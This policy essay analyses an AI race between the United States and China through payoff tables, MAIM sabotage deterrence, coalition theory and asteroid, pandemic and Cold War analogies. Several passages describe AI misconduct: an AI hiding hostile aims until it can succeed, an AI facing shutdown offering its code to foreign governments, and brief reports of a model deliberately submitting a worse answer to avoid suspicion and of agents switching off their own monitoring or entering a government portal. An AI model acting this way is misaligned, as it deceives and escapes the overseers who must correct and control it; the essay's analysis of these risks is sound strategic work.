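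One danger of racing is war, because a rival that expects to be permanently at the winner's mercy has a strong reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. The racing state could escape this danger if its rivals hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to keep the project secret, but the buildings and electricity use would be hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win. That requires a very close race, which would eliminate the safety margin Aschenbrenner hoped an American lead would provide.

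Another danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. To gain such an advantage, it would have to improve much faster than every other AI system, which would leave its developers very little time to work out how to control it.

The third danger is that power becomes concentrated at home. Whoever controlled the system would be stronger than the courts, Congress and the rest of the armed forces, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

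This argument is strong against anyone who accepts both assumptions, though much weaker against someone who expects AI to bring large but temporary leads, as most evidence up to late 2026 suggests. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a technology spreading gradually through the economy would probably not give one state a decisive advantage.

A race is a trust dilemma only if racing is so dangerous that a state would rather not do it even when its rival is holding back. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, they will go ahead. Whether states race therefore depends on how large they think the risks are.

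### A worked example

The payoffs in this example are invented. A state that wins the race safely gets 10, and the loser gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 6. Loss of control costs each state 100, no matter which of them caused it. Its probability is $p$ if one state races and $2p$ if both do, and two racing states have equal chances of winning. Each state can then expect:

- $10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$ if it races alone
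- $6$ if both hold back
- $5(1-2p) - 200p = 5 - 210p$ if both race
- $-100p$ if it holds back while its rival races

If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice when $10 - 110p$ is more than 6, which means $p$ is below about 3.6%. If the rival races, racing is better when $5 - 210p$ is more than $-100p$, which means $p$ is below about 4.5%.

| Risk $p$ | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Kind of game |
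|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 6 | 0.8 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4% | 5.6 | 6 | −3.4 | −4 | Trust dilemma |
| 5% | 4.5 | 6 | −5.5 | −5 | Holding back is always best |

At 2%, each state races and gets 0.8, although each would get 6 if both held back. At 4%, neither wants to race alone, but each will race if it expects the other to. At 5%, a state should hold back even if its rival is racing, because joining in would double its own risk, so two states that both believed this would hold back without a treaty.

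In the trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back too is above $5 - 110p$. If the risk $p$ is 4%, it needs to be 60% confident, and at 4.4% only 16%. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that verification doesn't need to be close to perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. With their illustrative payoffs, 11% confidence would be enough.

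But that low figure comes mainly from their assumption that racing alone is worth only 2, compared with 10 for mutual restraint. In the 4% row, mutual restraint is also much better than a mutual race, but racing alone is worth almost as much as mutual restraint, so a state needs much more confidence. The important comparison for designing inspections is therefore between mutual restraint and getting away with cheating.

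The thresholds depend on the invented numbers. If loss of control counted as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, they would fall to about 0.4% and 0.5%. A government that considers human extinction far worse than losing to a rival should therefore hold back even if it thinks the risk is small.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic model, in which one state can be ahead and taking precautions slows a state down. It puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of experts, and examines how bad the catastrophe must be to make a pause worthwhile. In one case, the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and the more capable state is very likely to win. By the paper's formulas, the two then face a trust dilemma if losing control is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is worse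 than that, both pause. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win lowers the range to between about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome in the model is that the leader pauses, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe, while the other state races in the hope of overtaking it. Advocates of racing fear this outcome, and it is a problem for proposals that the United States should pause first. In the model, the problem disappears if the laggard also thinks that losing control would be bad enough.

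### When the two states disagree about the risk

So far, both states have agreed on $p$, but real governments may not. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance. The rest gave a lower figure, so a government can find experts to support either a high or a low estimate.

Suppose Washington puts $p$ at 2% and Beijing at 4%, and each knows the other's estimate. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but it races too because it knows Washington will. Both think a deal would leave them better off, but Beijing can't rely on Washington's word because Washington expects to gain 1.8 by cheating. A penalty worth more than 1.8 would solve this, as would inspections that caught cheating early enough for Beijing to resume its own programme.

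If Beijing's estimate is 5%, the problem is harder to fix. Beijing will hold back even if Washington races. Washington can get 7.8 by racing alone, so it has no reason to sign an agreement that gives it 6. Because Beijing is more afraid, Washington won't believe a threat from it to race, and Beijing loses its bargaining power. The result would be the same with the two countries swapped.

Better evidence about the risk could therefore achieve more than further promises. If Washington raised its estimate of the risk from 2% to 4%, it would no longer want to cheat. But neither government will put much trust in the other's warnings, since each gains if the other is frightened into slowing down. Evidence from a government's own researchers, or from tests that both countries can repeat, would be more convincing.

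### Chance and players

This game represents AI as a probability of disaster, the same way it could represent an asteroid heading for Earth. Game theorists treat such an event as a move by chance. The players may be able to change its probability, as racing does here, but no one chooses the event by anticipating how they will respond. A superpower would enter the game as another player, with its own payoffs and choices.

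The models so far represent AI as a matter of chance. They all fit the danger reading and show that a shared danger can be enough to make mutual restraint rational, even if AI has no aims. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version of Roussel and colleagues' paper, KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI says that a state that loses control of superintelligence might have created "a new, superior rival". That describes a player, but the model includes only the harm from losing control and none of the rival's choices.

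Treating AI as a player would change how governments should interpret its safety record. Years without an accident are a good reason to lower an estimate of a random risk. But a hostile AI that planned ahead would behave well until it expected misbehaviour to succeed, so its record would be almost as likely to be clean as a loyal system's. Defence would change too, because an AI, unlike an asteroid, could look for ways around a safeguard or act before the safeguard was ready.

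A third player would change diplomacy the most, and in a way that weakens the third-power claim. Unlike an asteroid, which threatens both states and can't offer either of them anything, a third player can make offers, so it might become a powerful ally of one state against the other.

### Who would ally with whom

The sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of coalitions among three parties in 1956. He assumed that each party wants to control as many of the others as possible, that a stronger party controls a weaker one, and that allies can add their strengths together. If the strongest party is weaker than the other two combined, everything depends on the weakest. The middle party already controls the weakest, so it gains nothing by joining the strongest, which would then control it. But both of them gain by allying with the weakest. (China was in this enviable position when Nixon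 visited Mao in 1972.)

Some invented strengths show what this implies for AI, if it were a player:

| United States | China | AI | Coalitions that Caplow's theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | AI with either state |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | The United States with China, or China with AI |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | None |

William Gamson's rival theory predicts that allies will divide the gains in proportion to their strength, so each party wants the weakest partner that still lets it win. In the second row, only an alliance between the United States and China fits this prediction. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) puts both theories into a more general mathematical form.

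On either theory, the United States and China unite against AI only while it is stronger than each of them but weaker than both together. Before that, each would rather recruit it, and afterwards an alliance is too weak to help. The period in between might be short. If AI's strength grew 4.6-fold in a year, as the capacity to run AI agents did in the year to mid-2026, it would rise from 5 to 9 in less than five months. Strength may not grow as fast as computing capacity, but a treaty could easily take longer than five months to negotiate. This is a reason to reach an agreement early, even though, in theory, that is when states will least want one.

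Caplow's theory is a crude guide to world politics because it assumes that everyone knows how strong the others are and ignores what they intend to do. Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) argues that states form alliances against the greatest threat, which isn't always the greatest power. In Walt's account, how threatening a state is depends on its total resources, its proximity, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. This explains why Western Europe sided with the United States after 1945 against the Soviet Union, which was weaker but much closer.

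By these standards, AI is an unusual threat. It has almost no resources of its own, but it already runs on computers inside both countries, and its ability to attack other computers is growing fast. Its intentions are the most uncertain part. Each government has decades of evidence about the other's intentions, but none of the incidents in 2026 established that an AI system had a lasting aim, so it is unsurprising that the two states still arm mainly against each other. Clear evidence of a hostile aim would probably unite them more than another jump in AI's abilities would.

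### A state that sides with AI

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses how an AI might divide its opponents. It cites researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI facing shutdown could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. The AI would do best to choose governments with little to lose. This fits Walt's theory that states rarely join the side that threatens them, and that those that do are usually weak and short of allies.

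The main reason to refuse such an offer is that the AI would no longer need its ally after winning. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that a state expects to lose the race and get 0. Accepting the AI's offer would get it 10 if the AI keeps its promise and −100 if it doesn't, so the state should accept only if it is more than 91% confident that the AI will. But if its leaders value living under a rival's domination at −50, about 45% confidence is enough. A state that promises not to humiliate the loser therefore also makes an AI's offer less attractive to its rival.

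A government could side with AI without thinking of it as an alliance. If it was falling behind, it might release a system it couldn't reliably control and tell itself it was using a weapon. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid lagging behind a rival. In the two-state game, this choice is called racing. The practical danger of a state siding with AI may therefore be the familiar one that a state desperate to keep up will take reckless risks, and a government could guard against it without deciding whether AI is an actor.

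### Could anyone deter or bargain with an AI?

*Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes deterrence as a clearly communicated red line backed by a credible commitment to penalize anyone who crosses it. An AI with many copies is hard to threaten. Deterrence also requires reassurance, because a threat works only if its target expects to be spared for complying. A company that discovers an unwanted aim in a model will probably retrain the model however well it has behaved, so a model with such an aim would have little reason to reveal the aim or to bargain.

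Rendall and colleagues describe the result as a security dilemma between people and AI. People fear that the AI will gain power over them, and the AI expects them to shut it down. Both might then have an incentive to strike first, even though both would prefer to cooperate.

Rapid growth makes this worse, as the philosopher Simon Goldstein has argued using a standard model of war. Suppose that people and an AI are dividing something worth 100, and that each side would lose 10 by fighting. If people have an 80% chance of winning a fight today, they can expect 70 from fighting. If their chance will fall to 20% next year, the AI can then expect 70 from fighting, so it won't accept less in a deal, which leaves people with at most 30. The AI can promise today to be generous next year, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. People therefore do better by fighting now, although a peaceful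 division would spare both sides the losses from fighting.

People could still agree to a deal with an AI if it grew slowly, or if it accepted limits on its computing power that they could check. But an AI that accepted such limits would give up the independence that makes it a strategic actor, so bargaining is most likely to work with an AI that people could still control anyway.

### Threatening a rival's AI project

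The same calculation can push a state towards war with a rival that is about to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang responded to this problem in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that any great power would sabotage another's AI project before it could lead to total dominance or to loss of control over a system that endangered everyone. The saboteur would perhaps secretly corrupt a training run or, in the extreme case, destroy data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

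The proposal also includes ways to make this standoff more stable. States would agree on a ladder of increasingly severe sabotage, say which kinds of AI development would provoke it, allow inspections, and keep data centres away from cities. The threats are aimed at governments and companies, so the proposal treats AI as an instrument or a danger and doesn't require it to be a player.

The worked example suggests how MAIM could help. At a risk of 2%, a state gets 7.8 by racing alone and 6 under mutual restraint. If sabotage would leave it with nothing, a 23% chance of being sabotaged is enough to make racing unattractive. Critics at RAND have objected that a state that gives up its AI programme loses just as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it may as well race. They are right if the state would be holding back alone, but if its restraint also leads the rival to hold back, it gets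 6 and has something to lose by racing. MAIM therefore works much better together with an agreement than as a threat alone.

A more serious objection is that nobody can say exactly when to attack. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that mutual assured destruction works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the red line could be fully autonomous AI research, and that deterrence doesn't need perfect precision. They point out that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

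That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a change in who does the research is harder to detect than a blackout. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could estimate the company's speed-up only within a wide range. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible. He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage because their data centres are too large to bury easily beyond the reach of conventional attack, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Sabotage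 could plausibly cause delays, but Mowshowitz asks what a few months of delay would achieve, and notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to stop it. He thinks the threat could be real and still fail because the other side didn't believe it.

Convincing governments that they could lose control of superintelligence would make mutual restraint more attractive, but it could also make a surprise attack more likely if talks failed. Rendall and colleagues observe that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will underestimate the risk of losing control, but are also less likely to start a war to prevent it.

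Mazarr fears that MAIM would lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that agreed rules would at least reduce it. They are probably right if governments would resort to sabotage anyway, but otherwise a formal doctrine might lead governments to see attacks on data centres as normal.

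Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and make their own harder to destroy by hiding, dispersing and defending them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also seek stability through AI infrastructure that can survive an attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so no single moment would give one country total dominance. If he is right, neither country has much need to threaten the other's data centres. But hardened data centres would protect the leader while it extended its lead if AI research suddenly began to accelerate itself.

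Hardening also matters if AI itself becomes the threat. Under MAIM, each country's AI projects are within the other's reach by design, so an outside power could try to shut down a system whose owners had lost control of it. Hidden and well-defended data centres would be safer from foreign attack, but if their owners could no longer turn off the AI inside them, anyone else would find it much harder to do so.

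## The asteroid analogy and its rivals

People who want Washington and Beijing to unite against AI usually compare it with another threat to both countries, such as an asteroid, an alien attack, the Soviet Union or a virus. They rarely draw up payoff tables. Most of these comparisons assume that a common danger makes rivals put their rivalry aside, a claim that can be tested against history.

### Tegmark's asteroid

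The best-known form of the asteroid analogy comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. People would presumably rush to deflect it. He says that half of AI researchers give AI the same odds, and that the main responses have been denial, mockery and resignation.

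His figure comes from a 2022 survey that about 17% of the invited researchers answered. The question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and a differently worded question had a median answer of 5%. "Half" would be near the top of the range in the larger survey that Roussel and colleagues cite, so his figure is high but not far-fetched.

The title refers to *Don't Look Up*, Adam McKay's 2021 film satirizing the response to climate change. The object in the film is a comet, but Tegmark calls it an asteroid. The essay likens each of the usual reasons for not worrying about superintelligence to an excuse for ignoring the asteroid. For example, it likens believing that AGI is impossible to insisting that "there is no asteroid".

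Tegmark discusses China under the heading "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first". He had backed a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he says the loudest objection was that China would not pause. He doubts that six months would decide the rivalry, and he calls the race to superintelligence a "suicide race" that only "it", the AI, would win.

He uses two analogies in the essay. The asteroid illustrates how people respond to a warning, and in a later interview with Time he again chose the film as the best picture of where AI is heading, "if the asteroid represents superintelligence". To show why superintelligence itself might be dangerous, he writes of "alien digital minds" and compares people to the West African black rhino, which humans drove extinct because they were smarter and had other uses for its habitat and horns. The objection that asteroids have no goals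 therefore doesn't refute him, but it is more relevant when somebody uses the asteroid to predict how governments will behave.

### From a common danger to a common interest

Applied to the United States and China, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence could kill or disempower people everywhere.
2. It would not spare the country that built it.
3. Getting it first is therefore no protection.
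4. So the two countries should stop competing over AI and deal with the danger together.

Versions of this argument were common in the second half of 2026. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, argues for making AI safety a shared priority instead of racing for dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* calls on Trump and Xi to end a competition that makes loss of control more likely. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, points out that a model that helps terrorists is equally dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou.

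But Singer thinks that a grand bargain may be too ambitious and that the two countries can cooperate without trusting each other. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo (2026) wants the US to outcompete China on the technology while working with it on the risks. These aims are more modest than the asteroid analogy suggests, since it's hard to imagine two countries competing over an asteroid that is about to hit them both.

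The asteroid analogy also understates how much cooperation AI requires. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett used asteroid defence as an example of a problem that one country can solve alone. If the United States deflects the asteroid, everyone is safe, whatever China does. Eradicating a disease is harder, because the country that does least can undo everyone else's work.

Loss of control resembles eradication in this respect. Suppose that two countries each send a mission to deflect an asteroid, and that each mission has an independent 10% chance of failing. The asteroid hits only if both fail, which has a probability of

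$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%.$$

Now suppose that each country builds a superintelligence, and each system has an independent 10% chance of escaping control. One escape is enough for a disaster, so the probability is

$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.9) = 19\%.$$

The asteroid analogy understates the case for cooperation in one respect. A second asteroid mission cuts the risk from 10% to 1%, while a second AI project raises it from 10% to 19%. Even if the United States made its own system perfectly safe, it would still face the 10% risk from China's.

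### How AI differs from an asteroid

Asteroids are natural, whereas American and Chinese companies are building AI on purpose. This makes the danger from AI easier to remove in principle, because the two governments could order the companies to stop. But unlike in a joint asteroid mission, each government would have to give up something valuable and check that its rival had done the same.

AI is also profitable. Tegmark anticipates this objection under the heading "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable", and he agrees that superintelligence could help to end disease and poverty if its goals matched ours. He answers that these benefits are worth nothing if it destroys us first. That is true, but much of the profit arrives before superintelligence and goes mainly to whoever leads, which gives the two countries something to fight over. Friedman concedes that, for this reason, neither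 will be eager to accept limits. The comet in the film is a closer match for AI because it is full of valuable minerals, and it doesn't unite anybody. The American president calls off the mission to deflect it so that a technology company can mine it, and cuts Russia, India and China out of the deal. Those three countries prepare their own mission, which blows up at launch.

Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile found one about 40 to 90 metres across, later named 2024 YR4. By late January, astronomers put the chance of it hitting Earth in December 2032 above 1%. Their estimate reached 3.1% on February 18, the highest ever for an object of that size, and fell almost to zero within a week.

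The estimate rose and then collapsed because the measurements improved. Early observations leave a long band of places where the asteroid might be on the day. If every point in the band is equally likely, the chance of a hit is roughly Earth's width divided by the band's length $W$:

$$P \approx \frac{12{,}700\ \text{km}}{W}.$$

If the band of the asteroid's possible positions is 1.27 million kilometres long and includes Earth, the chance of impact is 1%. If astronomers narrow the band to 410,000 kilometres and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1%. If further observations move the edge of the band past Earth, the risk disappears. The real calculation is more complicated, but American, European and Chinese astronomers can all do it from the same public data.

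Nobody can do this for superintelligence. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) objects that imagining something terrible doesn't mean it will happen. Companies hold most of the evidence that would help, and Friedman (2026), in *Es hora de dar la voz de alarma sobre la IA*, accuses those in both countries of not being candid about how little they understand their own models. Zhao (2026), in *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI*, replies that when the harm could be irreversible, "preparation must precede certainty". Space agencies began to plan for an asteroid when the chance of a hit was still about 1%, which supports Zhao, but they had agreed on that threshold years before. Washington and Beijing have no agreed estimate of the risk from AI to which they could apply a threshold.

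Finally, an AI model, unlike an asteroid, might change its behavior because somebody is watching, which would make it a strategic actor rather than a matter of chance. The Claude Mythos model, for example, handed in a worse answer to avoid looking suspicious.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that if superintelligence kills everyone, it won't matter who built it, who hoped to profit or whether it had aims. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks losing to China would be worse than extinction. But it applies only if everyone dies, and lesser harms are likely to affect some countries more than others. For example, a commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation, which compares a hostile AI to "a clever unseen insurgent", argues that China is more exposed to hijacking because it has more robots. The reply also assumes that governments already consider extinction likely enough to give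 up the benefits of racing, which is the point in dispute.

### What the two countries do about real asteroids

The United States and China share warnings about asteroids. In 2013, the year a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, the UN General Assembly endorsed plans for two international bodies. The International Asteroid Warning Network pools observations, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group considers how to respond. NASA and China's space agency belong to both. When the estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth passed 1%, the network issued a notice and the planning group discussed the asteroid in Vienna.

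The United States and China cooperate less on deflecting asteroids. Since 2011 a US law, the Wolf Amendment, has forbidden NASA to spend money on bilateral cooperation with China unless it first certifies to Congress that the work poses no risk to security. The restriction does not apply to work through the UN bodies, because they are multilateral. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour, with help from Italy but not from China. China has announced a similar test, and while astronomers were tracking 2024 YR4, a Chinese defence technology agency advertised jobs in planetary defence.

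A reasonable explanation for this split is that publishing an asteroid's position gives a rival no advantage, whereas a deflection mission uses rockets and guidance systems that also have military uses. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. AI safety has the same problem, because a test that reveals how a model breaks into networks also helps people who want to break into them.

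The danger from 2024 YR4 was not shared equally either. The possible impact sites stretched from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia, and included neither the United States nor China. Only a much larger asteroid would threaten every country.

So even with real asteroids, the United States and China exchange warnings through the UN but build their defences separately. The same arrangement for AI would still be a large improvement on what they share now.

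### COVID-19

COVID-19 is a harder test because it did threaten both countries. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people than normal died worldwide in 2020 and 2021. The virus spread across borders, and neither country could protect itself by defeating the other.

On January 24, 2020, Trump thanked Xi and praised China's "transparency". But by March he was talking about the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army brought it to Wuhan. In July the United States gave notice that it would leave the WHO, which Trump said China controlled. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 60% in 2019 to 73% in the summer of 2020, according to the Pew Research Center.

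Scientists did better than governments. On January 11, 2020, Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released the virus's genome through a colleague in Australia, and vaccine developers started work within days. On January 12, the Chinese authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification". American capacity to cooperate had also shrunk. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's staff in China fell from about 47 in early 2017 to about 14 when the pandemic began.

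Blame seems to explain much of the collapse. The virus emerged in China, and once American politicians held China responsible, Beijing had reason to treat an investigation into the virus's origins as an attack. An AI disaster would probably lead to more blame, because AI models have well-known developers. When OpenAI's agent got into the Australian Medicare portal, Australia's prime minister complained about OpenAI rather than about a danger common to humanity.

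Friedman opened his September 2026 column with Trump's prediction, from February 2020, that the coronavirus might miraculously go away in April. He uses the pandemic to warn leaders against waiting too long. But the pandemic also counts against his hope that a serious enough threat will bring the United States and China together, because relations between them got worse when they faced one in 2020.

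Rivals have cooperated against disease before. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the WHO campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the programme. Fear can't have been the main reason, since both countries had already eliminated the disease at home. Cooperation was easier because the vaccine worked, was cheap, and could be shared without strengthening the other side's army. The rivalry continued, and the Soviet military secretly developed smallpox as a weapon during the campaign.

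### Reagan's aliens

Ronald Reagan imagined a common enemy that, unlike an asteroid, had aims. During a private walk at the Geneva summit in November 1985, he asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. Gorbachev said it would, and Reagan promised the same, according to Gorbachev's 2009 account of the conversation. Reagan told a version of the story at a Maryland high school a few weeks after the summit. Gorbachev mentioned it in a speech in February 1987 and said he wouldn't dispute the idea, though he thought it was early to worry about an invasion.

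Reagan returned to the subject at the UN on September 21, 1987. He said that the world's differences would quickly vanish "if we were facing an alien threat from outside this world". He then suggested that war and the threat of war were an alien force already present.

Less than three months later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range land-based missiles. Their own countries had created the danger that led them to negotiate, so the second half of Reagan's thought is more useful for AI than the first. Nuclear weapons have no aims, their owners find them valuable, and a large war would destroy both sides. Both sides had been afraid for decades, so fear alone didn't produce the treaty. Gorbachev also had to stop tying the missiles to American plans for missile defence and accept inspectors on Soviet soil.

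The alien analogy assumes that everyone on Earth would take the same side. Hernán Cortés's landing in Mexico in 1519, with a few hundred men, is about the closest historical parallel to an alien arrival. The Tlaxcalans, who had been fighting the Aztecs for generations, first fought Cortés and then joined him. Tens of thousands of local allies helped him take the Aztec capital in 1521. Tlaxcala received privileges from the Spanish crown but lost its independence.

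That history fits the coalition theories better than it fits Reagan's hope, and Amodei's country of geniuses might find allies in the same way.

### AI in the place of the Soviet Union

Friedman and Mundie can point to a real alliance between the United States and China against the Soviet Union. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, and Chinese leaders feared a larger attack. Nixon went to Beijing in February 1972. Pearson's *US Opening to China* (2026) lists reducing Soviet influence among the aims of the Shanghai Communiqué, the joint statement that ended the visit. In it, the two countries said that neither would seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and that both opposed anyone else's attempt to establish it, but they didn't name the Soviet Union.

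In September 2025, before the two men used this comparison, their main argument was about trade. They said that AI will be in every product, from pacemakers to power grids, and that Americans won't buy a Chinese artificial hip that collects data and adjusts itself unless they can trust the AI inside. Friedman joked to economists in Beijing that by 2030 the two countries would be able to sell each other only soybeans and soy sauce. He called the alternative "co-opetition", in which the two countries compete for the best AI but agree on a way to prevent the worst outcomes.

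Mundie proposed building a "trust adjudicator" into every AI system. It would check each action before the system took it, first against the laws of the country concerned and then, where no law applied, against widely shared moral principles. He and some colleagues had tried training a language model in basic moral reasoning on 200 fables from two countries, and he said the small experiment showed promise. Three working groups, modelled on US-Soviet arms control talks, would handle the technology, the law and the diplomacy.

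Such a referee would be very hard to build. Both countries outlaw theft and murder, but Chinese law also restricts political speech, so a referee that enforced local law would enforce censorship in China. Each military would have to accept a component that its rival had helped to design. If, as Mundie holds, only AI can regulate AI, the referee could have the same faults as the systems it supervises. In 2026, OpenAI agents switched off their own monitoring, which is a reason to doubt that an internal referee would stay in place.

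By May 2026 the argument had shifted from trade to hacking and now included the Soviet Union. In the column for The New York Times, Mundie explains that the United States and China had already recreated mutual assured destruction in cyberspace. Each had planted malicious software in the other's systems, and each knew that if it shut down the other's power grid, it would lose its own. Terrorists and criminals with AI agents have no power grid to lose, so this deterrence doesn't work on them. That is a persuasive reason for the two governments to cooperate, and it requires only that AI be a good tool.

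Mundie himself remarks that the common problem is a technology and not a country, and this is the weak point in the comparison with 1972. An alliance against a country works by adding strength to one side. The Soviet Union had to keep dozens of divisions on the Chinese border that it could otherwise have sent elsewhere. Combining American and Chinese strength has no comparable effect on a technology. The two countries are also building AI themselves, which was not true of the Soviet Union, and it might advance faster if they pooled their research.

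Nixon sought better relations with both China and the Soviet Union. In May 1972, three months after visiting Beijing, he signed the first strategic arms limitation agreements with the Soviet Union. Good relations with each communist power gave him leverage over the other. A government could use good relations with AI as leverage over China only if AI is an actor, and in that case China could do the same to the United States.

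The precedent does support the narrower claim that governments with very different aims can share intelligence about a common danger. In the communiqué, the United States and China set out their disagreements, including those over Vietnam and Taiwan, in separate statements, and they cooperated anyway. From around 1980 they jointly ran listening posts in western China to monitor Soviet missile tests. They could presumably share some information about AI agents too. But they cooperated after China had come close to war with the Soviet Union, and neither country has had a similar experience with AI.

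Mundie, who takes part in a dialogue with Chinese experts, said in 2025 that they often seemed far more worried about AI's dangers than many people in American industry or government. If that is still true, it is the US government that needs convincing. In *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China*, Friedman (2026) predicted in November that both countries would fully grasp the scale of AI in 2027, as an astonishing opportunity and an unprecedented threat. He seems to concede that they hadn't yet done so.

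Some writers doubt that either side is ready to cooperate. CounterPunch's *Embrace Russia, Contain China?* (2025) cited the US-Soviet arms race as a reason to expect Friedman's plea for cooperation to be ignored. After the May summit, Wright's *Donald Trump’s Nixon Moment That Wasn’t* (2026) said that Trump had replaced hardheaded diplomacy with an imagined personal bond. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, AEI's *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict’s Future* (2026) still described competition between the great powers as "unrelenting". These judgements concern the two leaders and world politics more than AI, and a serious enough incident could overturn them.

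### Yang's pathogen

Yang thinks commentators have judged Trump and Xi against the wrong model, the Washington–Moscow hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis. Their September summit produced a proposal for a channel to report AI incidents, which by several accounts amounted to an open line between two senior economic officials. A hotline suits nuclear weapons, which belong to a handful of states, are kept in known places and are controlled through a chain of command. It also suits the one AI danger on which Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024, when they said humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

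Yang argues that most AI risk isn't controlled through a chain of command. His evidence is the spread of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models. Chinese models handled a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 and a majority by September, and American companies use them too. A dangerous capability could therefore reach either country from the other, or from a user in a third country whom neither government had heard of. Yang wants an early-warning system like those countries use for disease.

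The comparison to a virus works best for models with downloadable weights. Once thousands of people have copies, nobody can recall them, just as nobody can recall a virus. The comparison works less well for the most capable closed models, which stay in a few data centres that their owners can switch off. Another difference is that people still do nearly all the copying of AI models, whereas viruses copy themselves.

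COVID-19 showed that a country can be punished for reporting an outbreak, which is a problem for any early-warning system. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, the United States and many European countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. A government that reported a dangerous failure in one of its own AI systems could expect investigations and bans on its products. It would also reveal something about its best models to its rival. Yang's proposal would need to protect whoever reports first, perhaps with a promise that the other side won't respond to a prompt report with sanctions.

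An arrangement for reporting AI incidents would require much less than an alliance. The United States and China would only have to agree on what counts as an incident and tell each other when one happened, roughly as they already do for asteroids. They wouldn't have to agree that AI was an enemy, or even that superintelligence was possible.

### The analogies compared

The table adds nuclear war, Reagan's real "alien force", and the country of geniuses. The last row describes AI itself as of late 2026.

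| Analogy | Does it have aims? | Do people make it? | Does it bring benefits? | Is the danger shared equally? | What policy follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | No | No | No | Only if it is very large | Share warnings; one capable country can deflect it |
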